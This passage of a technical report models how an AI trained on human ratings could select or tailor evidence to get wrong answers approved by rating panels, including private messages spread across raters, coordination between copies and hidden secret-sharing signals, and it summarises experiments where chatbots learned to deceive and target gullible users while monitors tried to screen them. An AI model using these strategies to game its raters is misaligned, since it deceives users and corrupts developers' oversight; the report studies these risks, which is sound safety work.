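*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) adapts the theorem to this situation. The state of the world produces one body of evidence, which all the jurors see. An ideal reader interprets that evidence as well as possible without knowing the truth. Each juror matches the ideal reader's verdict with a probability above one half, and the jurors' misreadings are independent. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reader. Its chance of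 being right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 1.

In the single-rater example, the evidence points the right way for 200 of the 300 answers and the wrong way for the other 100. Suppose each rater reads the evidence as the ideal reader would 80% of the time. A single rater is then right on 60% of the answers, a majority of five on 65% and a majority of eleven on 66%. No panel can exceed 67%, because adding raters corrects for misreadings but not for the errors that the evidence policy causes. These figures, and those for panels and noisy raters below, were calculated for this reference and are not published results.

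Within each kind of evidence, the raters' misreadings are independent, but the theorem's competence premise does not always hold. When a wrong answer comes with convincing evidence, a rater in this example is right only 20% of the time, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence and says that realistic decisions almost never satisfy both premises.

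In Dietrich and List's courtroom example, evidence misleads by accident, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. But an AI that selects evidence chooses how often it misleads, and the AI's best choice can change with the number of raters.

### The effective number of raters

Statisticians often summarise dependence between votes by a correlation, which is 0 when knowing that one rater was right tells us nothing about another and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. If n raters each have a chance p of being right and every pair has the same correlation, the number of correct votes has variance

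n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

With independent raters the bracket is 1. The share of correct votes therefore varies as much as it would with a smaller number of independent raters:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the formula to teams of language models and uses it to approximate the accuracy of a majority vote. With a correlation of 0.2, five raters count as 2.8 independent ones and eleven as 3.7. However many raters the developer hires, they never count as more than five independent ones. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority is therefore right at most about 84% of the time on this approximation.

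The effective number can be badly misleading when the correlation has a single source. Many studies of dependent voting assume an opinion leader who sways the other voters, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into covariances and correlations. In a simple version, the leader and all the raters have a 70% chance of being right, and each rater copies the leader with a fixed probability. Two raters' votes are linked only if both copy, so the correlation is the square of the copying probability.

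Suppose raters copy the leader 25% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each rater is still right with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, so a very large panel gets the answer right anyway. If raters copy 30% of the time, that probability falls to 0.49, and a very large panel is wrong whenever the leader is, so its accuracy is 70%, the same as one rater's. The correlation rises only from 0.06 to 0.09, and the approximation would predict about 93% accuracy for the second panel. A developer who knows only the average correlation can't tell these two panels apart.

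### Drawing a panel at random

The AI can now adjust its evidence to the number of raters. The developer draws n raters from a large pool that is one third lenient, one third middle and one third sceptical. All of them see the same evidence, and the majority decides. The AI knows the make-up of the pool but not who is on the panel. As before, one answer in three is correct.

| Raters per answer | Strictest rater the evidence convinces | Answers that pass | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Panel's accuracy |
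|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Sceptical | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Middle | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Middle | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 11 | Middle | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Very large | Middle | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the AI fits its evidence to the sceptical rater, it can attach that evidence to half of all answers, and every panel approves them. If it fits the evidence to the middle rater, it can attach it to two thirds of answers, but a third of the pool rejects them. This weaker evidence is therefore better for the AI only if panels approve it more than 75% of the time. A panel of three approves it 74% of the time (20/27), so the AI keeps the stronger evidence. A panel of five approves it 79% of the time, so the AI switches to the weaker evidence.

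The larger panel helps the AI for the same reason that large majorities are reliable in Condorcet's theorem. Two thirds of the pool will accept the weaker evidence, so a single rater rejects it one time in three, but in a large panel the sceptical raters almost always lose the vote. The median rater, a middle rater in this pool, then decides the vote, and the AI has no reason to offer stronger evidence than she requires.

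Moving from three raters to five requires two more judgments per answer and lowers the panel's accuracy from 83% to 67%, the same accuracy as rejecting every answer. Adding raters beyond five leaves accuracy at 67%. Larger panels pass more correct answers but also an equal number of additional wrong ones, because the AI has set its evidence so that half of the answers carrying it are wrong.

Drawing raters at random protects a small panel. A fixed panel with one rater of each type passes half the wrong answers, because the AI can count on the middle rater's vote. With three raters drawn at random, two or more may be sceptical, so the AI does better by presenting the stronger evidence. Adding more raters removes this uncertainty, and the result returns to that of the fixed panel.

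### Pools in which a larger panel gets better evidence

The effect reverses if the median rater is much stricter than the raters the AI would target when only one person judges each answer. Suppose 45% of the pool is lenient and the other 55% has a prior of 1/11. These strict raters need a likelihood ratio of 10, which the AI can supply for 40% of answers. With one rater, the AI does better by showing no evidence and relying on the lenient raters, so 45% of wrong answers pass. Showing no evidence is still best with three or five raters. A panel of seven would approve an unsupported answer only 39% of the time, which is below 40%, so the AI switches to the evidence that convinces strict raters, and the share of wrong answers that pass drops to 10%.

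A milder reversal can happen with only the three standard types. Suppose 51% of the pool is lenient, 25% middle and 24% sceptical. With one rater, the AI shows no evidence, because that gets 51.0% of answers approved, while evidence fitted to the middle rater gets 50.7% approved. With three raters, the approval rates are 51.5% without evidence and 57% with evidence fitted to the middle rater, so the AI provides that evidence, and the share of wrong answers that pass falls from 51% to 43%. But with a very large panel, the lenient majority always decides the vote, so the AI goes back to showing no evidence and every wrong answer passes.

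Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, give a more general account for answers whose quality varies by degree. Each rater's cutoff is a hidden draw from one distribution, and an answer passes with k approvals out of n. The AI then has to satisfy the kth most easily convinced rater on a panel it can't see. If the density of cutoffs is strictly log-concave, as a bell-shaped one is, the sender reveals more when

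- the panel shrinks while k stays the same
- k rises while the panel stays the same
- both rise by the same number.

Enlarging a majority-rule panel from three raters to five has two opposing effects. Going from two approvals out of three to three out of four makes the sender reveal more, but going from three out of four to three out of five makes it reveal less. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how enlarging a panel under majority rule affects how much the sender reveals.

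Adding raters can raise the approval rate. For example, when the distribution of raters' cutoffs peaks at 1/2 and answer quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, one rater approves 55% of answers under the AI's best policy, and a majority of three approves about 61%. With a very large panel, the share approaches 100%, because the median rater accepts an answer of average quality and the AI hardly needs to provide evidence.

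### Targeted proofs and a random panel

When answers can be wrong in more than one way, drawing raters at random also makes it harder to choose evidence that will persuade a coalition. In the example with misquoted and outdated sources, a fixed panel approved every answer because each single proof persuaded rater C and either A or B.

Suppose the developer instead draws three raters from a large pool in which the three types are equally common. A proof that the quotation matches still persuades types A and C, but it wins 74% of the time because the panel may contain two or three raters of type B. The general endorsement, which persuades every type, always wins but can accompany only 80% of the answers.

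The AI does best by mixing general endorsements with single proofs. Out of 100 answers, 40 are correct, 30 misquote and 30 use an outdated source. The AI gives the general endorsement to 32 of them: 16 correct answers and 8 with each error. It gives each of the other 68 a single proof, as before. All 32 endorsed answers pass, and so do about 50 of the others, so about 82% pass in total.

| Panel and evidence | Answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
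|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel of A, B and C, single proofs | 1 | all |
| Random panel of three, single proofs | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Random panel of three, general endorsement | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Random panel of three, best mixture | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Random assignment thus blocks about a fifth of the wrong answers that the fixed panel passed. It is a weak defence, because the best mixture still passes more wrong answers than the endorsement alone, and it weakens as the panel grows. The same mixture passes 86% of answers with five raters and 92% with eleven, and the share approaches 100% with a very large panel, since each proof appeals to two thirds of the pool.

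### Raters who make random mistakes

The raters in these panels respond to evidence mechanically, approving whenever their posterior reaches the cutoff. Real raters get tired or click the wrong button. Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, model this by giving each receiver a habit, such as choosing either option half the time, and a cost for departing from it. For a rater with an even habit who gains 1 from a right decision and 0 from a wrong one, the chance of approval at posterior x is

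1/(1 + e^(−(2x − 1)/ε))

where ε measures the noise. As ε shrinks to zero, she becomes the ideal rater again. At ε = 0.1, she approves 12% of the time at a posterior of 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. The sudden step in her response has become a smooth slope.

Duboscq and de Gournay work through Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom with this kind of judge. The prosecutor can no longer stop at a posterior of 1/2, because at that point the judge convicts only half the time. She raises the posterior to a level where conviction is likely, which means her evidence incriminates fewer innocent defendants. In the three cases they plot, with an even-handed, a gullible and a stubborn judge, the prosecutor wins fewer convictions than she would from a rational one. They claim this holds for any habit, but a judge whose habit is to convict almost everyone would convict more than the 60% that a rational judge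 does.

For a rater with a prior of 1/3, an even habit and ε = 0.1, the AI's best posterior is about 0.62. The AI then backs only 30% of wrong answers, and the rater approves 28% of all wrong answers, compared with 50% if she made no mistakes. A single noisy rater is equivalent to one drawn at random from a pool with a bell-shaped spread of cutoffs, so the AI has to allow for the times when her cutoff is high.

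Averaging removes this protection. If five such raters vote and their mistakes are independent, the AI lowers its target posterior to about 0.58, and 35% of the wrong answers pass. With a very large panel, the share of wrong answers that pass approaches 50%, the same as if no rater made mistakes.

Noise can also make selective evidence easier to learn. If a rater switches abruptly from rejecting to approving, a slight improvement in the evidence usually changes nothing, so a system that learns by small adjustments gets no guidance. Noise makes the response gradual, so every improvement raises approval slightly. Duboscq and de Gournay used this property to solve Alonso and Câmara's example of the three voters who all lose, using standard gradient ascent. Starting from random policies, it found the three messages that each rule out one state. When they allowed six or nine messages, the extra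 ones went unused or duplicated the others. The method was less reliable on a larger problem, in which a ranger tries to steer a hunter away from protected land. It often settled on poor policies when the noise was very small and messages were few, while heavy noise hid the best policy.

But noise weakens coalitions that rest on thin margins. In Alonso and Câmara's example, the two voters who carry each decision expect to gain only 0.05 from approval. At ε = 0.1, each approves 62% of the time and the third almost never does, so the proposal passes about 39% of the time instead of always. The sender does even worse with a large panel split equally among the three voter types. Only about 41% of the panel approves after any of the three messages, so the proposal almost never wins a majority.

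The proofs about quotations and sources still work with the same amount of noise because their margins are wider. After seeing that the quotation matches, type A raters approve 97% of the time, type C 73% and type B 1%. A fixed panel of three passes 71% of answers instead of all of them. But on average 57% of a large mixed panel approves, so a large enough panel still passes every answer, right or wrong.

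## Evidence shown separately to each rater

In every panel discussed so far, all the raters saw the same evidence, as they do in most of the rating data described earlier, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. Evidence that the whole panel sees is a public signal, even if it appeals to one group of raters more than another. Evidence is a private signal when the AI shows it to one rater and may show the others something different.

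In a conversation with a single rater, like those in PRISM, the rater can ask for a source or say what bothers her about an answer, and the AI can respond to that doubt privately. A prompt can also reveal a rater's prior before the AI answers, as when someone writes "I'm a nurse and was taught the opposite." A system that stores notes from earlier conversations may know her prior even if she doesn't mention it. These clues are most useful to the AI when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because they then describe the person it has to persuade.

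Private channels can help the AI in two ways. It can fit evidence to each rater, which raised mean approval in the standard pool from 1/2 to 13/18 when the AI knew every rater's type. It can also choose which raters see convincing evidence about which answers. This second advantage requires several raters to judge the same answer after seeing different evidence, for example if three people question the assistant separately about an answer and then vote on it. None of the datasets described earlier combines votes in this way, though the largest developers publish too little to rule out that they do.

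### How often the AI can mislead each rater

*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies a sender who wants a group of people to adopt a product and can send each of them a separate message. In the basic model there are two states of the world, and each person's gain from adopting doesn't depend on what the others do. The sender commits to a policy in advance, and her reward depends on which people adopt.

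Babichenko and Barman (2017), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, set out three properties that some optimal policy always has. Each message amounts to a recommendation that its receiver will follow. In the good state, the sender recommends adoption to everyone. In the bad state, she recommends it to receiver i with a probability no higher than a limit aᵢ, which they call the receiver's persuasion level:

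aᵢ = the smaller of 1 and [γ/(1 − γ)] × [i's gain from adopting in the good state / i's loss from adopting in the bad state]

Here γ is the probability of the good state. Babichenko and Barman assume that all receivers share a prior and differ in their payoffs, but rescaling the stakes as described earlier turns different priors into different payoffs. For the lenient, middle and sceptical raters, the formula gives the familiar limits of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 of the wrong answers.

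What remains is to decide which raters the AI misleads about the same answer.

### The standard panel under majority rule

With a public signal, the AI could get a fixed panel of one lenient, one middle and one sceptical rater to pass at most two thirds of the answers. Now suppose it shows evidence to each rater separately. As before, 100 of the 300 answers are correct and an answer needs two approvals to pass. The figures for this panel and its variations are original calculations, not published results.

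| Answers | Lenient rater | Middle rater | Sceptical rater | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct | approves | approves | approves | pass |
| 100 wrong | approves | approves | rejects | pass |
| 50 wrong | approves | rejects | approves | pass |
| 50 wrong | approves | rejects | rejects | fail |

The lenient rater approves everything, so a wrong answer needs only one more vote to pass. The AI therefore never gets both the middle and sceptical raters to approve the same wrong answer. The middle rater can supply the extra vote for half of the wrong answers and the sceptical rater for another quarter, so 3/4 of the wrong answers pass, and 5/6 of all answers.

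The AI can't do better, because a wrong answer passes only if the middle or the sceptical rater approves it, and between them they can approve at most 1/2 + 1/4 of the wrong answers.

The panel is now right on only 150 of the 300 answers. It would have been right on 200 if it had seen no evidence and rejected everything, and also on 200 under the best public signal. This happens even though there are only two states and all three raters want correct answers approved.

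The raters could discover this only by comparing what they saw, because the answers each one approves are correct as often as if she had worked alone with an AI that knew her type. Half of the answers that the middle rater approves are correct, as are two thirds of those that the sceptical rater approves.

### Why the overlap between messages matters

The AI could change how much its misleading messages overlap across raters without changing how often it misleads each one. It could mislead the sceptical rater only about answers on which it also misleads the middle rater (full overlap), or it could decide at random, separately for each rater, whether to mislead them. The next table compares these policies on the wrong answers.

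| How the AI chooses whom to mislead | Average approval | At least two approve | All three approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 7/12 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Independently for each rater | 7/12 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| Middle and sceptical raters never together | 7/12 | 3/4 | 0 |

If the developer averages the votes, it doesn't matter how much the raters' approvals overlap. If the developer requires a majority, the AI does best when the approvals are spread across answers, because a third approval of the same answer adds nothing. If every rater has to approve, the AI does best when the approvals overlap as much as possible.

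Arieli and Babichenko express this in terms of the sender's reward. A reward is supermodular if each further approval is worth at least as much when more people have already approved. Unanimity is an example, since the last approval brings the whole reward. They show that the best policy for a supermodular reward correlates positive recommendations as much as possible. A reward is submodular if each further approval is worth no more when more people have already approved. They also solve the submodular case for anonymous rewards, which depend on how many people approve and not on who they are. In the standard panel, the AI's best policy for an anonymous submodular reward is the one in the bottom row. It keeps the number of approvals on a wrong answer at one or two, and this even spread avoids adding approvals where they are worth least.

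A majority vote of three fits neither description, because the second approval is worth everything and the first and third are worth nothing. In a 2017 talk, also called *Private Bayesian Persuasion*, Arieli listed this "supermajority" reward as a third case with its own solution. For the numbers in this panel, the solution takes a simple form. Let x be the share of wrong answers that pass when k approvals are required. The largest possible x is the largest number up to 1 for which

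min(a₁, x) + … + min(aₙ, x) ≥ kx

The right-hand side counts the approvals that the passing answers need. On the left, each rater contributes at most her persuasion level, and at most one approval for each passing answer. If the persuasion levels are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and two approvals are required, then at x = 3/4 the left side is 3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/2 and the right side is 2 × 3/4 = 3/2.

Three copies of an AI, each talking to a different rater, could coordinate like this without communicating, because they share the same weights and could follow the same rule. They could use any feature of an answer that the raters don't notice to choose which raters receive convincing evidence. Independent messages require no such rule, and 5/8 of the wrong answers still pass, compared with half under a public signal.

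### When a public signal does equally well

Private messages don't always help the AI more than public ones. With a single rater, the two are the same. If the standard panel must approve unanimously, the best private policy gets a quarter of the wrong answers approved, the same share as public evidence fitted to the sceptical rater.

Private messages also add nothing when the raters are identical and the developer averages their votes. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* gives this as the kind of case where a sender does not need private channels. With three middle raters, the AI gets a mean approval of 2/3 whether it messages them privately or shows them all the same evidence. When the raters differ, private messages help even under averaging, because the AI can fit the evidence to each rater.

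Arieli mentions in a talk that tools from cooperative game theory give an exact condition for a public signal to be best. To see how they apply, suppose the raters are identical and the AI's reward for unanimous approval can be split into shares, one per rater, so that any group's shares add up to at least what the AI would earn if only that group approved. Then the AI's average reward for wrong answers can't exceed the persuasion level times the full reward, and a public signal reaches that limit.

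Under unanimity or averaging, equal shares of 1/3 meet this condition. Under majority rule, any two raters can earn the AI the full reward of 1, so each pair's shares would have to total at least 1. All three shares would then total at least 3/2, which is more than the available reward of 1.

### More raters, more wrong answers

With private messages, adding raters helps the AI even if the new raters are just like the old ones. Kerman and colleagues give the formula for identical voters who each approve when they think the proposal is at least 50% likely to be good. If the prior is λ and the proposal needs k votes out of n, the sender's best chance of success is the smaller of 1 and

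λ × (n + k)/k

With a prior of 1/3 and evidence shown separately to each rater, the pass rate is 5/6 when two of three votes are required, 8/9 for three of five and 17/18 for six of eleven. With a public signal, it is 2/3 in every case. The pass rate for three identical middle raters happens to equal that of the standard panel.

Larger mixed panels are even more vulnerable. Suppose nine raters, three of each standard type, judge every answer, and an answer passes with five approvals. The three lenient raters always approve, so a wrong answer needs two more approvals from the other six. Those six can supply an average of 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 = 2.25 approvals for each wrong answer. The AI can therefore pass all 300 answers, whereas with public evidence it would pass 200.

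### Why some studies find that private evidence doesn't help

These results assume that raters vote sincerely, and studies that make other assumptions reach different conclusions. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, Wang (2015) finds that a sender never does better with private messages than with public ones. In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019, last revised 2024) find that private messages can bring about any outcome in a large election. Kerman and colleagues' results lie between these two. The table lists the assumptions behind each result.

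| Source | Messages to different voters | How voters decide | Voters' own information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | independent | as if their vote were decisive | none | private no better than public |
| Kerman and colleagues | may be correlated | sincerely | none | private better unless every vote is required |
| Kerman and colleagues | may be correlated | sincerely, but only if no voter would do better by voting otherwise | none | private better in a panel of five, but not in one of three |
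| Heese and Lauermann | may be correlated | as if their vote were decisive | yes | any outcome possible in a large election |

A strategic voter asks how likely the proposal is to be good, given her own message and that the other voters are split. Wang assumes that voters reason this way and that the sender draws each message separately from the same distribution.

In the standard panel, the sceptical rater would then always vote no, while the lenient and middle raters would approve if they saw convincing evidence. The AI would show each of them that evidence for every correct answer and for 71% of wrong ones, with a separate random draw for each rater. A wrong answer passes only if both raters see the convincing evidence, which happens half the time (0.71 × 0.71). The middle rater knows that her vote affects the result only when the lenient rater has also seen convincing evidence. Evidence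 shown to both has a likelihood ratio of 2, so she approves. Two thirds of all answers pass, the same as with public evidence.

Wang's formula has this structure for any number m of required votes. The sender misleads each voter at the mth root of the public rate, so she misleads all m voters at once as often as she would with a public message. This is her best case, but private messages also allow equilibria in which so many voters always reject that no single vote could change the result, and in those she gains nothing.

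Correlating the evidence shown to each rater can restore the sender's advantage. In Kerman and colleagues' car-ban example, where the prior is 30%, a public study wins approval 60% of the time. If the government instead sends private studies, sincere committee members approve the ban 58% of the time when the studies are independent and 75% of the time when they are correlated.

To achieve this, the government hires an honest economist, who reports the truth to one randomly chosen member, and a partisan one, who reports to the other two. The partisan always recommends a beneficial ban and recommends a harmful one with probability 9/14. If the ban is harmful, each member therefore receives a favourable report with probability 2/3 × 9/14 = 3/7, the most she would tolerate.

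A strategic member would not follow these recommendations. If the ban is beneficial, all three members receive favourable reports, so one member's vote can't change the result. If it is harmful, any favourable reports go to exactly two members, and each of their votes is decisive. A member with a favourable report therefore knows that her vote matters only if the ban is harmful, so she should vote no. Game theorists call this the swing voter's curse. The standard panel's private policy has the same weakness, since every wrong answer passes by exactly two votes to one.

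The sender can remove this weakness by persuading one more voter than she needs, so that no vote is ever decisive. Kerman and colleagues show that this is the best she can do if sincere voting must be an equilibrium and the rule doesn't require unanimity. The price is that each success with a bad proposal uses up more approvals. For identical raters with a prior of 1/3, the pass rates are:

| Raters | Votes needed | Public evidence | Private evidence, no vote ever decisive | Private evidence, sincere raters |
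|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

In a panel of three, persuading one extra voter means persuading all three, so the private policy is no better than a public one. In larger panels, needing one extra vote is a relatively small disadvantage.

### Large elections in which voters have their own information

The voters in Heese and Lauermann's model have different standards of proof, and each privately receives noisy information that the sender doesn't control. Some voters are partisans who always vote the same way. Without the sender's messages, a large electorate of strategic voters almost always chooses the policy that would win if everyone knew the truth. Neither a public message nor independent private messages change this.

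The sender can reverse the result with correlated messages of uncertain quality. The sender almost always tells every voter the truth, but occasionally sends nearly everyone an empty message and tells the few remaining voters the opposite of the truth. In the equilibrium that Heese and Lauermann construct, the election is closest when most voters have received the empty message. A strategic voter who has been told "correct" reasons that her vote matters only in a close election, where her message is probably false, so she votes "wrong". Since voters are almost always told the truth, the usual outcome is that nearly all of them vote against it.

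The sender doesn't need to know the voters' preferences or what they have learned privately. An earlier version of the paper, *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections* (2019), reports effects with as few as 17 voters. The later version adds that the method still works when a large share of the voters are sincere. But the theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium produces the outcome the sender wants. The earlier version notes that when voters want the same thing, there is also an equilibrium in which the election nearly always reflects the truth.

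If all the raters were sincere, this policy would fail, because nearly all of them would receive the truth and vote accordingly. The policy in the standard panel, by contrast, works on sincere raters and fails on strategic ones.

### How raters vote

Sincere voting better describes raters who are told to label what they think. To vote strategically, a rater would need to know how many others judge the answer, how the developer combines the votes, and what evidence the AI shows the others, and few raters would know all this. She would also need to care more about the panel's verdict than about giving her honest opinion, as the instructions ask. The 5/6 pass rate is therefore more relevant to a panel of three with private channels, and Wang's result is little reassurance for such a panel.

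Tying raters' pay or continued work to agreement changes their incentives, but it doesn't make them reason like Wang's voters. Suppose the sceptical rater on the standard panel loses work whenever she disagrees with the verdict. When she sees no convincing evidence, she knows that the answer is wrong. But the panel passes 100 of the 150 answers on which this happens, so she agrees with the verdict more often if she approves all 150. Once the middle rater's two colleagues approve everything, she has the same reason to do so, and all 300 answers pass. This is the equilibrium that Kerman and colleagues set aside as unappealing.

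Like Heese and Lauermann's voters, raters who check claims for themselves, as HelpSteer3's instructions encouraged, have information the AI doesn't control. If the raters are sincere, this information helps less than the theorem about large elections suggests. Heese and Lauermann note that the classical jury theorem, which assumes sincere voting, holds only if the voters' information is precise enough relative to their prior. A brief internet search might not be precise enough to outweigh a persuasive conversation.

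### Evidence that reaches some raters and not others

Real channels often fall between public and private. Two raters might read the same conversation while a third reads another, or a senior rater might review everything her colleagues saw. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) models a sender with several channels, each of which reaches some receivers. One receiver "information-dominates" another if she sees every channel that the other sees, so she is at least as well informed whatever the sender does.

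These pairs fully determine how useful a set of channels is to the sender. One set is at least as good for her as another, for every prior and all payoffs, exactly when every dominating pair in the first is also a dominating pair in the second. If a set has no dominating pairs, she can do anything she could do with fully private messages.

The AI can send one rater a private message even if every document is seen by more than one rater. Suppose rater 1 sees documents A and B, rater 2 sees B and C, and rater 3 sees A and C. To reach only rater 1, the AI puts a random 0 or 1 in document A. In document B it puts the same digit to mean "approve" or the other digit to mean "reject". Rater 2 sees only the digit in B and rater 3 only the digit in A, so neither can tell which message was sent. Cryptographers call this secret sharing, and Babichenko and colleagues use it in their proof.

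The number of channels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of receivers. Four documents are enough for six raters if each rater sees a different pair. But human raters are unlikely to decode messages split between documents, so the theorem describes the most an AI could achieve and probably overstates the danger from partly shared evidence.

Dominating pairs do limit the AI. In the standard panel, suppose the sceptical rater can also read everything the AI shows the middle rater. Under the AI's private policy, she could tell that an answer is wrong whenever only one of them receives convincing evidence. The AI would have to change its policy, and could then get at most 2/3 of the answers passed, as with public evidence. The result is the same if the middle rater can read everything shown to the sceptical rater.

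Raters may also see one another's evidence by accident. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies how much a sender loses by using messages that remain persuasive even if each receiver sees up to k messages meant for others. In the worst case, the best private policy gives the sender a higher payoff by a factor that grows in proportion to 2ᵏ until it reaches the order of n, the number of receivers. So if raters often talk to one another, an AI may have to give up much of what it could gain from private messages.

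### Finding the best private policy

Private messages also make the AI's problem easier to solve. When the sender needs k votes and must send every voter the same message, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the best result. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti show that the best private policy under the same voting rule can be found in polynomial time, even with many states of the world. The same holds when several candidates compete and the one with the most votes wins.

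A public message changes everyone's beliefs together, so the sender has to find a single belief that satisfies k voters. With private messages, she can work out separately how often each voter will tolerate being misled, and then choose which voters to mislead at the same time.

Babichenko and Barman prove that with two states the best private policy is easy to compute for every reward that depends only on how many raters approve, including averages and all k-vote rules. If the reward is submodular but also depends on who approves, an efficient algorithm can guarantee a share of the best result arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%). They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP.

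*Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* shows that, with two states and a submodular reward, independent messages already achieve this 63%. For example, suppose one approval is enough and the AI can mislead each of n raters about 1/n of the wrong answers. If it never misleads two raters about the same answer, every wrong answer gets an approval. With independent messages, the share of wrong answers that get an approval is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 70% for three raters and approaches 63% as n grows. The AI can use the same independent messages for every submodular reward, so it doesn't need to know which one the developer uses. The guarantee doesn't cover majority rule, which isn't submodular.

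These results assume that one rater's vote doesn't affect another's payoff, which is false when raters are paid for agreement. *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (2024) studies receivers who affect one another and finds that computing the best policy, whether public, private or in between, is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes manageable if only a limited number of receivers could depart together from the sender's recommendations. The computational difficulty doesn't protect a panel whose members are paid to agree, because the AI can benefit, without a sophisticated policy, from an equilibrium in which everyone approves everything.

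## What training and persuasion experiments show about tailoring

In theory, knowing each rater's type raises an AI's approval in the standard pool from 50% to about 72%. Two kinds of experiment bear on whether this happens in practice. Some train a chatbot on feedback from a mixed population and check whether it starts treating people differently. Others measure how much information about the listener helps a persuader.

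### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. These ratings stood in for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in chat products, which companies can use as free training data. This feedback comes from the person who asked the question, so the AI has often learned something about its judge before it answers.

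The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In most settings, a copy of the same model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then updated the chatbot to produce more of the former and less of the latter, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples that don't need to be paired. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

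Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | Opening situations | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 76,800 | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | 12,800 | A successful booking, though the booking tool always failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
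| Advice on a risky choice | 25,600 | Advice that led them to take the risk, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the first experiments, every user gave this kind of exploitable feedback, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

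The booking setting is the closest to the persuasion model in this report's earlier sections. The user cannot see the tool's error message, so her approval depends on what the AI tells her happened. The AI doesn't need to tailor its message, because no user can check it. In the therapy setting, users know what the AI is encouraging them to do, but only some reward it, so they differ more in their values than in their priors.

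### When only 2% of users can be exploited

Most people in a therapy-style chat would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore split the simulated users into "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. Each conversation came with background notes on the user, which described gameable users as, for example, gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

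Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the share was smaller.

The selection step may partly explain how so few people could steer the training. Only 6.25% of conversations became positive examples, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could have supplied up to a third of those examples. Williams and colleagues don't report the actual share. As with any average of many raters, the AI gains from pleasing a small group if it can confine the behaviour to that group.

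### How the chatbot told users apart

The notes made identification easy, perhaps too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried weaker clues in a population that was half gameable.

- They removed the notes but left the user's type fairly clear from the opening message. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- They made the opening message ambiguous. The chatbot struggled to separate the groups in conversations of one turn but had no trouble with two.
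- They kept the notes but replaced gullibility with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. This too was learned faster than the original version, possibly because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.
- They gave both groups identical openings, so that only the conversation itself could reveal the user's type. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

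The colour result matters for rating projects because a developer who hides everything that looks relevant to persuasion, such as stated beliefs or signs of trust, may still leave in a harmless-looking detail that correlates with how a person votes.

The last result shows the limits of guessing. When half the users are gameable, those two rates mean that 79% of the harmful answers reach people who will reward them. If only 2% were gameable and the rates stayed the same, the figure would be 7%, and training would discourage harmful answers because nearly all of them would annoy their recipients. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. Their experiment with 2% gameable users used the version with explicit notes, so it doesn't establish that an AI could find so small a group from faint clues.

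### What happened when a second model could veto

Williams and colleagues tried to stop the behaviour by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, screen conversations before training. They tested four versions. One used a generic question about harm, and another used a list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and discarded anything above 2. The fourth kept the vetoed conversations and used them as examples of what not to do. Screening often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

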